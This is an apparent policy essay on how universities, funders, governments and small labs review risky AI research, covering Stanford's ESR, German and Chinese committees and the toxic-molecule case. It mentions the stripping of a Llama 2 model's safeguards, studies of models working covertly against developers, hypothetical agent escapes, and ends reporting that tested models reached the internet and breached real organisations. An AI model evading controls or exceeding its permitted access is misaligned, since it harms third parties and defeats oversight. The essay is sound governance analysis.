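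Stanford HAI's *Managing Risks in AI-Powered Biomedical Research* (2025) recounts that in 2022, researchers reported repurposing a drug-discovery system to search for toxic molecules. It generated more than 40,000 in six hours. The work was done on a computer, so it showed that the method was a problem without anyone having to make the molecules.

The Stanford team consulted federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, and concluded that the existing guidance was inadequate. Two Stanford chemists, Sadasivan Shankar and Richard Zare, published a call for action in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2022. The team then voluntarily returned to the ESR for more advice, but the ESR had no ready answer either. David Magnus, a bioethicist and one of its founders, said that researchers had been asking how to reduce the risk of misuse but "had no idea of what to do".

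The ESR responded by developing its own guidance. *Toward a framework for risk mitigation of potential misuse of artificial intelligence* (Trotsyuk, Waeiss and colleagues, 2024) sets out a framework for biomedical researchers that covers drug and chemical discovery, artificial data sets that could produce misleading results, and sensors that monitor patients. According to Stanford HAI's summary, it recommends building safeguards into models, restricting who can use them, checking the training data for bias and being open about how the models work. It also recommends that researchers review the risks and consult outsiders throughout a project, and suggests procedures for stopping the project when its risks outweigh its benefits.

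For a toxicity predictor, restricting access is probably the most useful of these measures. Being open about the model and its data could make things worse by helping someone else build a copy. A team would have to decide which advice suited its own tool, and the researchers had asked for help with exactly this kind of judgement.

The case shows that a panel can push a team past its first, fairly weak precautions, and that several projects with the same problem can lead to better guidance for everyone. It doesn't show that the review prevented any misuse, because Stanford HAI's accounts leave out what the team finally built or released. The framework also appeared about two years after the chemists' letter, longer than a one-year seed grant lasts.

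The panel accepted lighter commitments from other teams. One was developing a sensor to detect stress at work, which a repressive government or an oppressive employer could misuse. The panel approved the project after the researchers promised to explain in every paper what its privacy protections were and why they mattered. Another team wanted to build models that interpret images of the Earth. It argued that authoritarian states already had the data to build their own, so the project added little risk. Panel members objected that this was an assumption and suggested further steps, but they didn't require a reply. Lin and colleagues used much the same argument to justify releasing ARTEMIS. A panel reviewing a hacking agent would need to test that argument much more rigorously, by comparing the agent with the free tools attackers already have.

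### How the European Union does it

*Thorny Roses* (2023), a paper on dual use in language research, notes that every EU-funded project undergoes an ethics review. The EU's current research programme, Horizon Europe, has a budget of more than €90 billion for 2021 to 2027. It funds companies and non-profits as well as universities, so the review requirement can reach small labs that have no review board of their own.

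Horizon Europe largely kept the procedure of its predecessor, Horizon 2020. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* describes the steps in two of that programme's funding schemes. All applicants completed a checklist of ethical issues, and those who declared an issue had to explain it in an annex. After the scientific evaluation, every proposal in line for funding went through ethics review. In one scheme, the funder's staff first checked whether proposals with no immediate ethical issues needed full screening. Two or more outside experts did the screening, and serious or complex cases could go to a deeper assessment.

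Horizon Europe's application form asks whether a project will develop, deploy or use AI and, in a separate security section, whether someone could misuse the results, for example for crime, terrorism or weapons of mass destruction. The misuse question is more likely to flag a hacking agent, because the EU's guidance on AI deals mainly with human oversight, privacy, fairness and transparency. But applicants are the first to answer it, with a yes or no, and the Stanford figures suggest that some will miss the risk in good faith.

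| | Stanford's ESR | Horizon Europe |
|---|---|---|
| What the applicant provides | A statement of risks and commitments | A checklist, with an explanation of any declared issue |
| Who reads it | At least two members of a faculty panel | Funding staff, outside experts or both |
| Main concern | Harm to society after the research | Research ethics, including AI, with misuse in a security section |
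| Power over the money | The panel recommends and HAI decides | The funder can refuse or end a grant |
| After the award | Commitments in a written addendum | Conditions in the grant agreement, which the funder can check |

The EU's process is stronger on enforcement, because a team that ignores an ethics condition is breaking its contract. Stanford's is better suited to risks that no rule covers yet. The toxicity team could keep talking to the panel until both sides understood the problem, while an outside expert with a stack of proposals has less opportunity to do that.

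### The National Science Foundation's request

The US government has considered something similar. In August 2024, the NSF, a large federal funder of basic research, requested advice on research ethics under section 10343 of the CHIPS and Science Act. It asked, among other things, how to build ethical, social, safety and security considerations into its instructions for applicants and its review of proposals.

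Stanford HAI responded to this request with a letter. The NSF already requires applicants to explain how their research could benefit society, and Stanford HAI recommended also asking how it could cause harm. The NSF could then add one or two suitable reviewers to its existing panels, which might take less time than creating a separate process. Those reviewers would judge how likely the project was to do harm, whether it included a way to detect harm, and whether the team was qualified to deal with it.

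It is unclear what the NSF did with the responses. Since then, the politics of federal grants have made the idea harder to judge. The Hastings Center's *Submit a Comment* opposes a 2026 proposal from the White House budget office that would require political appointees to approve grant decisions. Those appointees could use a test of "harm to society" as a pretext to reject research that the administration disliked. Stanford's panel consists of other academics, which gives researchers some protection against this.

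### Where the mechanism falls short

The ESR's main advantage is its timing. The panel asks questions before researchers have fixed their design, so they can still easily change it, whereas conference ethics flags come after the experiment is over. But Bernstein and colleagues recognised that they also needed a way to return to projects later.

They planned to ask for a short update in each team's annual grant report. HAI's current seed grants last only a year, and Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants* requires a final report within 30 days of the project's end, which should cover findings, impact, future plans and publications. The call doesn't require teams to say whether they kept their promises to the panel, but HAI could add a question about this. *Vulnerability in research ethics* recommends that funders require ethical reflection in final reports as well as in proposals.

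The ESR also covers only projects that apply for participating grants. HAI required the review for seed grants in both 2025 and 2026, and the 2026 call offered about 25 grants of up to $75,000 each. An experiment like the ARTEMIS study is cheap enough to run without such a grant. It is less clear whether the review still covers HAI's biggest awards, which offer up to $500,000 in the first year. The call for initial letters in Stanford HAI's *2026 Hoffman-Yee Grant* includes a question about risks but doesn't mention the ESR.

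Bernstein and colleagues answer the worry about academic freedom by pointing out that researchers whose projects fail the review can look for money elsewhere. This is reasonable, but it also means that a determined team can avoid the review altogether. Closing this gap would take either many funders with the same condition or a university rule covering all research, and either would bring that worry back.

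Accidents during an experiment fall into another gap. Under Stanford's instructions, the IRB handles risks that arise during the research and the ESR handles those that arise afterwards. If a hacking agent escaped halfway through a project, the ESR would not cover it because the research was still under way, and the IRB's criteria do not include harm to outsiders. A sensible panel member might ask about containment anyway, but the instructions give applicants no reason to discuss it.

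The panel also depends on academics who have other jobs. About 15 people reviewed the 35 seed proposals, and each proposal had two readers, so each person read fewer than five on average. Magnus has said the biggest challenge is moving from 35 or 40 proposals to 400 or 4,000. At the same workload per person, 4,000 proposals would need about 1,700 reviewers. Bernstein and colleagues estimated that staff or junior researchers could halve the number of proposals that faculty had to read by clearing the low-risk ones first. This would help, but the screeners would have to recognise a dangerous capability in a one-page statement. The first panel's listed interests ranged from medical ethics to robotics and didn't include computer security or biosecurity.

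The founders hoped that other universities would copy the ESR. On its website, Stanford's Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences, which administers the review, thanks the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation for helping to expand it. The Rockefeller Foundation's *How to develop new institutional arrangements to help researchers* summarises a discussion the center organised on bringing such review to universities and industry. But it is unclear whether any other university has made its own grants depend on an ESR.

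The University of Pittsburgh has chosen a voluntary approach. Pitt Research's *RESI 2026 Small Grants Program* planned to award about three grants of up to $10,000 to researchers who want to study the ethical, legal and social implications of their work. A voluntary program is easier to introduce because it doesn't delay anyone's funding, but it will mostly attract researchers who were already interested in those implications.

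## Committees that review AI research: Germany and China

Germany and China have committees that can review AI research whether or not a grant depends on it, unlike Stanford's ethics panel, which reviews a project only if the researchers apply for certain grants. The German committees give advice, and researchers may go ahead against it. The Chinese committees can refuse permission, and some projects need a second review by experts the government convenes.

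### Germany's advisory committees

The Max Planck Society, a network of German research institutes, adopted rules on research risks in 2010. Britta Siegmund told the website Wissenschaftskommunikation.de in *Militärforschung* (2026) that the subject became a public issue in 2012, when two papers described gain-of-function experiments. These bird flu studies also led to the American dual-use rules. In 2014 the German Research Foundation (DFG), the country's main public funder of research, and the Leopoldina, its national academy of sciences, adapted the Max Planck rules for every discipline. The current version of their recommendations is *Wissenschaftsfreiheit und Wissenschaftsverantwortung* ("scientific freedom and scientific responsibility", 2022).

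The recommendations cover "security-relevant research", meaning work whose results someone could misuse to harm human dignity, life, health, freedom, property, the environment or peaceful coexistence. Such research is "of concern" if the misuse could follow directly and do considerable damage. Under the recommendations, researchers should analyse the risks, reduce them, consider the consequences before publishing and, as a last resort, give up the project. Institutions should write their own ethics rules and set up a committee for ethics in security-relevant research (KEF, from its German initials). A KEF can take cases from any field, so it needs no special rule to cover AI, whereas the American institutional review entity (IRE) handles only life-sciences research.

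By September 2024, Germany had at least 122 KEFs or similar bodies, which advised more than 300 institutions, according to *Scientific Freedom and Security Interests in Times of Geopolitical Polarisation* (Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert, 2024). The report is by the Joint Committee that DFG and the Leopoldina set up to support the KEFs. The Joint Committee leaves individual cases to the institutions.

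Most of the institutions have a specialised committee as their KEF, but more than a third use an existing ethics committee. The University of Mannheim's committee calls in two more members with suitable expertise for security-relevant cases. Fifteen Bavarian universities share a committee. The informatics department at the University of Hamburg has its own, whose questionnaire asks about misuse and military use as well as the welfare of test subjects. Hardly any universities of applied sciences have a KEF, although they do much of Germany's practical engineering research.

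These committees only advise, partly because Germany's constitution protects freedom of research and allows laws to limit it only to protect other constitutional values. DFG and Leopoldina also argue that scientists understand the work better than legislators do and can respond faster when it changes. Scientists stand to gain from that argument, but the slow progress of AI legislation gives it some support.

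### How a case reaches a KEF

The researcher normally starts a case. Under the Joint Committee's 2016 model statute, members of an institution should ask for the KEF's advice before beginning a project with significant security-relevant risks.

Funders can add some pressure. The DFG asks applicants to check their own projects and, if they see a direct risk of serious misuse, to explain how the benefits compare with the risks. Applicants attach a statement from the KEF if their university's rules require one. In calls for international projects on the bioeconomy and quantum technology, the federal research ministry told applicants to involve their KEF in advance if they had one. The ministry could set the same condition in a call for AI projects.

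A newer guide for the committees, DFG and Leopoldina's *Leitfaden für die Arbeit der Kommissionen für Ethik sicherheitsrelevanter Forschung*, makes a small but useful change to the first question researchers ask themselves. The question used to be whether their project was likely to be security-relevant, and is now whether they can rule this out on present knowledge, which few people who build a hacking agent could honestly do.

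Once a KEF has a case, the guide suggests that it consider:

- whether its members have the expertise to judge the project or need outside help;
- what the researchers, their partners and their funders want to achieve;
- how likely it is that the results will spread and lead directly to misuse;
- whether the project increases the risk, or comparable information is already public;
- how much damage misuse could do, and whether countermeasures exist;
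- what harm could follow if nobody did the research.

With a hacking agent such as ARTEMIS, most of the discussion would probably be about whether comparable tools are already public.

Misuse is "direct" if it takes no considerable further steps, judged by the skills, equipment and time they would require. By that test, a hacking agent that anyone can download and run is more concerning than a virus design, which someone still has to turn into a virus.

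The committee then decides whether conditions could reduce the risk enough and whether to review the project again later, which would be particularly useful for research on self-modifying agents. Possible conditions include a different method, a more careful choice of partners, security measures against release or theft, and a delay in publication. The researchers might also leave the most sensitive results out of the paper or share them only on request. DFG and Leopoldina accept that withholding results makes the work harder for others to check, and they would reserve complete secrecy for special cases.

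They decline to set general criteria or "red lines" because they think every case depends on local circumstances and a questionnaire should help researchers think for themselves. The drawback is that two KEFs could reach opposite conclusions about the same agent.

A KEF's vote doesn't bind anyone by itself. The PI keeps the final responsibility, even when the committee attaches conditions to a favourable vote. The vote carries more weight if a funder or journal wants to see it, and according to the guide, both increasingly do. A KEF can also refer a case to someone with more authority. In one engineering project with a clear military use, the committee recommended that the institution's board and the responsible federal ministry discuss the matter.

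### 124 cases in eight years

Four surveys by the Joint Committee found that KEFs discussed at least 124 security-relevant cases between 2016 and 2023 and gave nine of them a wholly negative vote. Based on the 122 committees that existed in 2024, that is an average of about one case per committee over eight years.

The surveys miss some cases. In the latest one, which covered 2022 and 2023, only 72 of the 142 contact persons responded, and their institutions had 59 of the 122 KEFs. Eleven KEFs had advised on at least 30 projects between them, so the other 48 apparently had nothing to report. If the KEFs that the survey missed were equally busy, the true total for the two years would be:

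30 × 122 / 59 ≈ 62 cases

This works out to one case per committee every four years. The true rate may be even lower, because people with cases to describe have more reason to answer a survey.

Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert conclude that research of concern is rare in universities. That is plausible, because most research couldn't do much harm whoever used it, and the definition covers only misuse that is both direct and serious.

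But the same survey contains good evidence of low reporting. The contact persons estimated their KEF's visibility within the institution at less than 50% on average, and a quarter of them put it below 30%. Some committees are hard to find with a web search, and only half of the contact persons said their institution had any information on the subject on a website. Researchers who know about the KEF also have to weigh its advice against the delay, since a review takes between a week and three months and a competitor may publish first.

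Stanford's experience suggests the same. In its Ethics and Society Review (ESR), either the team or the panel saw a dual-use risk in about half of the small projects. The ESR had a lower bar than "of concern", so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but definitions alone are unlikely to explain such a large difference. Under-reporting probably explains some of the low German count, but surveys that count only the projects that reached a committee can't show how much.

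The two negative votes in the 2022–23 survey are also limited evidence about dangerous experiments, because both objections were to the researchers' partners and neither depended on what outsiders could do with the results. The KEF saw one project, in energy research, as a clear case of cooperation on armaments. In the other, the Chinese partners were known to work with China's military.

The KEFs did look at dangerous results in biology. They told some teams to bring risky findings about potential pandemic pathogens back to the committee before publishing them, recommended a higher laboratory safety level than the state authority had required, and advised against creating variants that nobody had described before. These conditions would be good models for AI research.

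It is unclear whether any KEF has set them for an AI project. Two of the 30 cases came from computer science, but the survey results don't describe either, and another 15 have no subject listed. Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert think the missing details probably reflect confidentiality, which is understandable but stops committees from learning how others handled similar cases. The count to 2023 may no longer be the latest, because the Joint Committee has since produced another report, announced in DFG's *Wissenschaftliche Selbstregulierung und Sicherheitsverantwortung* (2026).

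KEFs also advise on a growing list of other matters, such as export controls, data protection, military sponsors and cooperation with countries such as China, often with no staff of their own. Members told the Joint Committee that they reach their limits when a complex field requires a lot of reading. Expertise tends to be lost when the chair changes, because the job is often attached to a vice-president's post. Such a committee would struggle to judge an unfamiliar AI agent, even if the research team voluntarily submitted it for review.

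### China's compulsory committees

China's general rules on ethics review, the Measures for the Ethical Review of Science and Technology, took effect in December 2023. They apply to research on people and animals, and to other work that may create ethical risks to life and health, the environment, public order or sustainable development. An experiment that involves only machines can therefore need review, though it almost never would under the American Common Rule. An institution working in the life sciences, medicine or AI must form a committee if its research involves ethically sensitive areas. The committee must have at least seven members, including some from outside the institution.

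On 3 April 2026 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other agencies issued separate measures for AI, which took effect the same day. Article 9 of the new measures refers back to the 2023 measures, so the duty to form a committee still seems to depend on whether the research is ethically sensitive. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026), an analysis with an unofficial translation, describes the duty more broadly, as applying to every university, research institute and company that develops AI.

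In China, if an institution has no committee, or its committee isn't up to the task, the principal investigator must apply to an outside service centre for review. Researchers with no institution must do the same, so an independent programmer who wants to build a risky agent at home is supposed to find a reviewer first. Neither the Common Rule nor the German recommendations impose this duty on independent researchers.

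The main organisational change is the introduction of service centres. Under the 2023 measures, researchers without a suitable committee had to ask another institution's committee for help. Local authorities and ministries can now set up specialised centres with full-time staff, which review projects, train people and give advice. A centre can't carry out both the first and the second review of the same project. The new measures also promise small companies more support with ethics review. The centres make sense for a five-person lab, but a centre that depends on fees from the people it reviews has some reason to be lenient. It is unclear whether supervision by the authorities will correct for that.

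The application has three parts. The PI describes the project, including its funding, algorithms, data sources, tests and expected users. A risk assessment follows, with plans for monitoring and emergencies. The PI also signs a commitment to follow the rules on ethics and research integrity.

At least five committee members must attend the meeting, and the membership has to include expertise in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law. Outside advisers can speak but not vote. The committee normally has 30 days to approve the project, ask for changes or refuse it. A team that disagrees has three working days to appeal.

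Article 15 of the AI measures tells the committee what to examine:

- human well-being, including whether the benefits justify the risks;
- fairness, including bias in data and algorithms;
- controllability, including whether a system copes with unexpected conditions and whether users can intervene;
- transparency about how the system works and what could go wrong;
- accountability, including logs that make each stage traceable;
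- privacy.

Two or more committee members can decide a case through a simplified review if it involves a project that poses no more risk than daily life, a minor change to an approved plan, or routine follow-up. If any of them gives a negative opinion, or if they disagree, the case goes to a full meeting. In a public emergency, the committee should normally decide within 72 hours.

After approval, the principal investigator has to report any change in the risks, and the committee usually reviews the project again at least once a year. It can suspend or end the work. Geopolitechs compares this to the regulation of medicines, but the comparison makes the system look a little better than it is, because the committee usually belongs to the researchers' own employer.

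### The second review

Three kinds of AI development need a second opinion after the committee has approved them:

- systems that combine humans and machines and have a significant effect on behaviour, emotions, life or health;
- models and applications that can influence public opinion or mobilise people;
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations that involve safety or health risks.

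The institution applies to its provincial authority, or to a ministry if it belongs to the central government. A group of experts examines whether the committee's opinion was reasonable and followed the rules, and should report within 30 days. The committee then makes the final decision based on the experts' opinion. Follow-up reviews happen at least every six months. In an emergency, the committee should finish its own review within 36 hours, before the experts begin theirs.

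Projects can skip the second review if another regulator already checks their ethics, for example when a company registers a generative AI service. This avoids duplicate work, but it means the largest commercial systems may be exempt while a university prototype with no product to register is not.

The 2026 measures added the service centres, AI expertise and criteria specific to AI, but they barely changed the list of research that requires a second review. The 2023 list had seven entries, four of them biological or medical. The three AI entries are nearly the same as before, although AI agents became far more capable between 2023 and 2026. The ministries can add to the list at any time.

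Institutions must register their committees and all listed projects on a national platform and file annual reports. Local authorities and institutions must also provide a channel for reporting violations. For penalties, the AI measures refer to existing laws on cybersecurity, data security, personal information and scientific progress rather than setting fines of their own. The law on scientific progress allows the authorities to take back public research money and temporarily ban offenders from publicly funded projects. A privately funded company therefore risks less than a university, unless it has also broken one of the data or security laws.

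The Chinese committees' behavior in practice is much harder to judge than that of the German ones. The annual reports could show how many projects the committees refuse or suspend, but the measures require institutions only to send the reports to the government, not to publish them. A committee that can stop a project may never do so, particularly if its members work for the company that wants the product.

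### Misuse in Germany, control in China

Neither system has a category for dangerous capabilities, although both can cover them under broader aims. The German recommendations come closer to naming one. They mention that researchers often deliberately develop compromising hardware and software, and break encryption, to improve cybersecurity. This is an example, so a KEF would still have to apply the general definition to such research.

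The definition is about misuse, so it works well for a hacking agent that criminals could download or a model that designs toxins. It works less well for accidents, such as a self-modifying agent escaping from its test environment, because nobody has misused anything. The committee could still recommend better isolation, since the guide lists security measures against release, but a PI worried only about an escape might reasonably conclude that the KEF was the wrong body to consult.

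China's criteria have nearly the opposite weakness. They include user control, logs, monitoring and emergency plans, which a reviewer should ask about when an agent might escape. But the risk assessment covers risks from the system's "expected application", and a criminal's use of a published model isn't the application its developers expect. The text doesn't require a committee to consider misuse, though a thorough one could do so by weighing risks against benefits, or through the broad references to public order and to life and health.

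The list for second review shows the same priorities. A system like the University of Zurich's AI persuaders would clearly be on it, because it can influence opinion. A hacking agent might count as an autonomous system used where there are safety risks, especially since the usual Chinese word for "safety" also means "security". A biological design model probably wouldn't be on the AI list, though making a new organism from its output could fall under the biological entries of the 2023 measures. A persuasive chatbot would then get more scrutiny than a model that designs viruses, which seems odd unless the main concern is political stability.

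### A committee designed for AI

Sara Jordan, then a public administration scholar at Virginia Tech, had already outlined a dedicated committee in *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee* (2019). She modeled it mainly on the American biosafety committee, because biosafety committees deal with science whose risks are very uncertain. The committee would judge only the kind and amount of harm a project could do, not the researchers' methods or the general value of AI.

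Jordan's proposed committee would have at least seven members, including experts in AI design and programming and at least one member of the community with no tie to the institution. Animal research committees include a veterinarian with real power, and Jordan proposed an equivalent role for someone who knows AI systems in depth. She also proposed a member to speak for the AI itself as its abilities increase.

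Biosafety rules sort organisms into four risk groups, and Jordan did the same for AI. A program in group 1 threatens nobody's welfare or ability to make decisions, like one that adjusts a video game to the player. Group 2 covers programs that cause limited harm people can prevent or correct, such as diagnostic software that weakens doctors' own skills. In group 3 the harm is significant, and researchers should develop countermeasures alongside the system. Group 4 covers programs that cause irreparable harm with no foreseeable countermeasure, such as a superintelligent system that copies itself beyond human control.

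The level of review depends on the risk group and the type of experiment. Teaching demonstrations on isolated systems are exempt. For some projects, the team only has to notify the committee, and for others it needs the committee's approval. A federal committee would advise on riskier work, including the deployment of a self-replicating or self-correcting system in a loosely controlled network. Both committees would review projects in the highest category, which includes deployment without a reliable off switch.

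Several parts of this design would be useful now. The form would ask about network access, cybersecurity and publication plans, and include a dual-use declaration. Since the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its own code, a plan to run it outside its isolated environment would plausibly go to the federal committee for advice. A public register of projects, modelled on those for clinical trials, would let outsiders see what committees were reviewing, which is now impossible in Germany and difficult in China.

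The risk groups are more dated. They are based mainly on harm to human decision-making and welfare, so an agent that breaks into computers doesn't clearly fit any of them. Jordan also exempted the purchase of commercial AI "for the purpose of researching its characteristics". That probably seemed harmless in 2019, but a team could now use the exemption to argue that it may study how well a rented model hacks, or how to bypass its guardrails, without telling anyone.

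Jordan acknowledged that rigid review board procedures take time and money, that powerful interests can capture a board, and that researchers with no fair way to appeal may start to evade it. The federal committee she proposed would also need an act of Congress.

### Advice or permission

| | German KEF | Chinese AI ethics committee | Jordan's design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Varies; usually several disciplines, with outside experts if needed | At least seven, with expertise in AI, its applications, ethics and law | At least seven, with AI experts and a community member |
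| Trigger | The researcher sees a security-relevant risk, or a funder asks for a vote | AI work that may pose ethical risks; a list for second review | Risk group and type of experiment |
| Powers | Advice and conditions; the PI decides | Approve, require changes, refuse, suspend or end | Approve or refer to a federal committee |
| Independence | Colleagues from the same institution, or a shared committee | In-house with some outside members, or a service centre; state experts for listed projects | In-house with an outside member; federal committee above it |

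The advantage of an advisory committee is that researchers lose little by consulting it. A PI who knows that the committee can't stop the project has less reason to play down the risks, and the discussion can be about how to do the work safely. This should matter most in the hardest cases, where the committee depends on the team to explain what an agent can do. The disadvantage is that teams that don't care about the risks can stay away, or come and ignore the advice.

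Compulsory review should catch some of the teams that would skip a voluntary one, and it lets a committee refuse research that worries it, not just write a letter. It is also more open to abuse, because "public order" is a vague ground for refusal and a government could use it against work that embarrasses officials. A German KEF can't forbid research, so it would be hard to use one to suppress anyone's work.

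Compulsory review also solves less of the problem behind Germany's low numbers than it seems to. A Chinese PI who doesn't recognise that a project may pose an ethical risk still won't apply to the committee, and one who wants to avoid review can describe a hacking agent as a tool for network maintenance. The threat of penalties gives researchers a reason to consider whether a project may pose a risk, but also a reason to decide that it doesn't.

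A university could require every AI team to state whether it can rule out serious misuse or an escape, but keep the committee's vote advisory so that the researchers still decide what to do. The committee would check a random sample of the teams that said yes, as suggested earlier for biology. These checks would also give the first real estimate of how many risky projects never reach a committee.

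## Small labs that have no review board

Unlike a university, a start-up or five-person non-profit has no central office that can require every AI team to answer a question about misuse. It also usually falls below the size thresholds in AI laws. China sends such groups to service centres for review, but in the US and Europe the people who think of a dangerous experiment often also decide whether to run it.

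### A drug company designs poisons

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in Raleigh, North Carolina, ran the search for toxic molecules mentioned earlier. It normally uses machine learning to look for new drugs. In 2020 it was invited to speak at a conference on chemical and biological weapons about how someone could misuse such software, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss federal institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, hosted the conference.

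In a 2022 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, the company's chief executive, Sean Ekins, and three co-authors described what happened next. *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, a set of slides by Ekins, reproduces the paper's opening. The team admitted that they had never thought about possible misuse, even while working on Ebola and neurotoxins.

Their software normally steers its designs away from toxicity, but for the talk the team made it favour toxic molecules. In under six hours it proposed roughly 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX, several other known chemical weapons, and new molecules that the software predicted would be even more toxic.

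All the checks Ekins lists came after the experiment. Spiez reviewed and approved the paper before the team submitted it. The authors had already removed sensitive details, and the journal's editor and reviewers cut more. Reviewers could see the full method, which was withheld from readers. The journal then accidentally published the paper before telling the authors.

Spiez was also not a fully independent reviewer. It had organised the conference, and one of the four authors worked there, although he contributed in a personal capacity. The National Institutes of Health had helped pay for the company's software, but even today's US life-sciences policy would probably not require a review of this experiment, because the policy is about biological agents. VX is a synthetic chemical, and the work was done entirely on a computer.

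The researchers then shut the experiment down and kept the results "under lock and key", according to an account quoted in *Six Hours, 40,000 Compounds, and Two Recent Publications on Dual Use*. Over the following months they received a call from the FBI, spoke to White House officials and the Australia Group (whose member countries coordinate export controls on chemical and biological weapons materials), and spoke at a workshop linked to the international body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons.

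Ekins and his co-authors later made ten recommendations. They said computing students should learn more ethics and companies should teach their scientists to recognise dual use. They suggested that developers could keep a waiting list of users, or run a model on their own servers to control what people do with it. They also wanted authors to disclose the potential for dual use in their papers, and regulators to limit access to the riskiest tools.

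Limiting access to one company's software would achieve little by itself, since the authors said similar open-source programs were readily available. They called themselves "one very small company in a universe of many hundreds", a line quoted in The Medicine Maker's *Discovery, Danger, and Duality*, and asked how many of the others had even considered misuse.

In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) called the fear of AI-designed chemical weapons unreasonable and pointed out that the world already has plenty of such weapons. That is a fair point about the added danger, because a poisoner doesn't need a new molecule. But somebody should have considered it before the experiment, when the team could still have decided not to create the list. Ekins now seems to agree. In his slides, he recommends weighing benefits against risks before starting and asks whether the work should have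 happened at all. He also calls for oversight of in silico research that could produce dual-use models, though he worries that restrictions on AI could turn into a broader attack on science.

### Who can stop a project

Small labs rely on several substitutes for a board, often more than one at a time.

| Substitute | Who can stop a project | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' judgement | The founders | They usually want the result |
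| Written publication policy | Whoever the policy names, often a senior employee | It applies mostly after the experiment |
| Commercial IRB | The board, if the study has human subjects | A privately funded lab can ignore it or try another |
| University partner | The university's board, for work its staff take part in | It rarely reviews experiments on machines alone |
| Funder | The funder, by holding back money | It sees proposals and reports, not daily work |
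| Contract with an AI developer | The developer, by ending access to its model | It has a stake in the results |

Founders can act faster than a committee. They can cancel a project within an hour of an agent doing something alarming. But they may not see a risk until an outsider asks about it, as Ekins and his colleagues discovered.

Official advice in the US also leaves the decision with a lab's own management. On 16 October 2026, three federal agencies published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly autonomous agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026), organisations should assess the risks before a test and start it only when their leadership is satisfied. The leaders of a five-person lab may well have designed the experiment themselves, whereas in a large company this step may bring in someone with no stake in it.

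Small labs differ in how much of their research they keep secret by default. In 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in California, decided to keep new results internal unless it chose to publish them. In 2022 Conjecture, a London start-up, published a policy on information hazards that sorts projects into secret, private and public. Palisade Research, another American non-profit, removed the safeguards from one of Meta's Llama 2 models in 2023 for less than $200 and reported the result without releasing the altered model.

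If a lab keeps its work secret by default, someone has to argue for publication, which should catch more hazards than relying on someone to object. But secrecy also sacrifices more scientific value, because outsiders can't check or build on the work. Palisade's approach kept most of that value, but readers still learned that the attack was cheap and that it worked. A publication policy also can't keep a self-modifying agent inside its test environment.

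Funders have more power over small labs than they tend to use. A non-profit with one main donor can't easily ignore that donor, who could require an ethics review as Stanford does. But donors seldom employ people who could carry out a review, and once a lab has its grant, it can change its plans without telling anyone.

### Borrowing someone else's board

Labs that study people can hire a commercial IRB, which usually charges a few thousand dollars for a first review. These boards follow the same rules as university ones, so they don't review experiments that involve only machines either.

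Commercial review boards are also paid by the clients whose studies they review, which raises a question about their independence. In 2009 investigators from the US Government Accountability Office sent a made-up study of a surgical product to three commercial boards. Two rejected it as too risky and the third approved it. One test of three boards can't show how common such failures are, but it does show that a client whose bad proposal is rejected may be able to get it approved by another board.

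The other option is a university partner. Gray Swan AI had university partners for ARTEMIS, and Sakana AI had one for its test on peer reviewers. Both companies got a review that protected the people involved, but neither got an independent opinion on whether to release the software.

Not having a review board can change what research a lab attempts. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. Three interviewees, two from non-profits and one from industry, linked the lack of formal ethics review in their sectors to less research on people, particularly in high-risk areas. One, a manager at a European non-profit, works around this by funding fellowships for university students, partly because universities can provide ethical oversight.

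Survey respondents rated ethics compliance at only about 1 on a scale from 0 (no impact) to 4 (high impact) when asked what had held back their research on people, compared with 2.6 for lack of time and 2.3 for lack of money. But about 71% of them worked in academia, where a board already exists and the main burden is waiting for it, so the average is weak evidence about a non-profit that has no board. Technical researchers rated ethics compliance as a bigger obstacle than social researchers did, at 1.6 compared with 0.67.

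Three interviews are thin evidence, and the people who agreed to talk were probably more interested than most in research on human subjects. Still, the pattern in them is worrying for dangerous capability research. "Uplift" studies give volunteers a difficult task, with or without an AI model, to measure how much the model helps. If the task resembles a step towards a weapon, the study is one of the best ways to find out whether a model is dangerous. A non-profit without a board may feel unable to run such a study, which would have received the most scrutiny, but it can still run a hacking agent on a test network without anyone's approval.

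Cost is also a reason to choose computational work over studies of people. One interviewee in the study by Bo and colleagues put computational work at less than $1,000 per paper, while another had given up a study of people and AI that would have cost about $300,000.

### Contracts with the developers

Evaluation firms test models for the companies that build them, so they depend on those companies for access. In 2026, OpenAI agreed to give four outside groups what it called "deep access" to its internal models and systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The groups are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, and depending on the assessment, they can see source code, training data and unfinished versions of models. Apollo will study whether models could work covertly against their developers, and METR will assess alignment and monitoring during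 OpenAI's largest training run of its kind.

These arrangements are valuable, and few universities have anything like them. But a developer that grants access can also withdraw it, and may control what the evaluator publishes. METR disclosed in its 2025 report on GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. OpenAI had a legitimate reason, since it had shared confidential information, but the requirement also allowed it to block the report. A later section covers wider programmes for researchers' access.

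Small labs that work under contract have a client that can stop a dangerous test, which most independent groups lack. But the client can do this only if it knows what the lab is doing. In 2026, four of the richest AI companies discovered that they had not known what was happening in tests run by the same contractor.

### The Irregular incidents

Irregular, an Israeli company formerly called Pattern Labs, tests how well AI models can hack. It raised $80 million in September 2025 at a reported valuation of $450 million, according to ComplexDiscovery, so it could have afforded an outside inspection of its systems. During its tests, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google reached the internet and got into the systems of real organisations.

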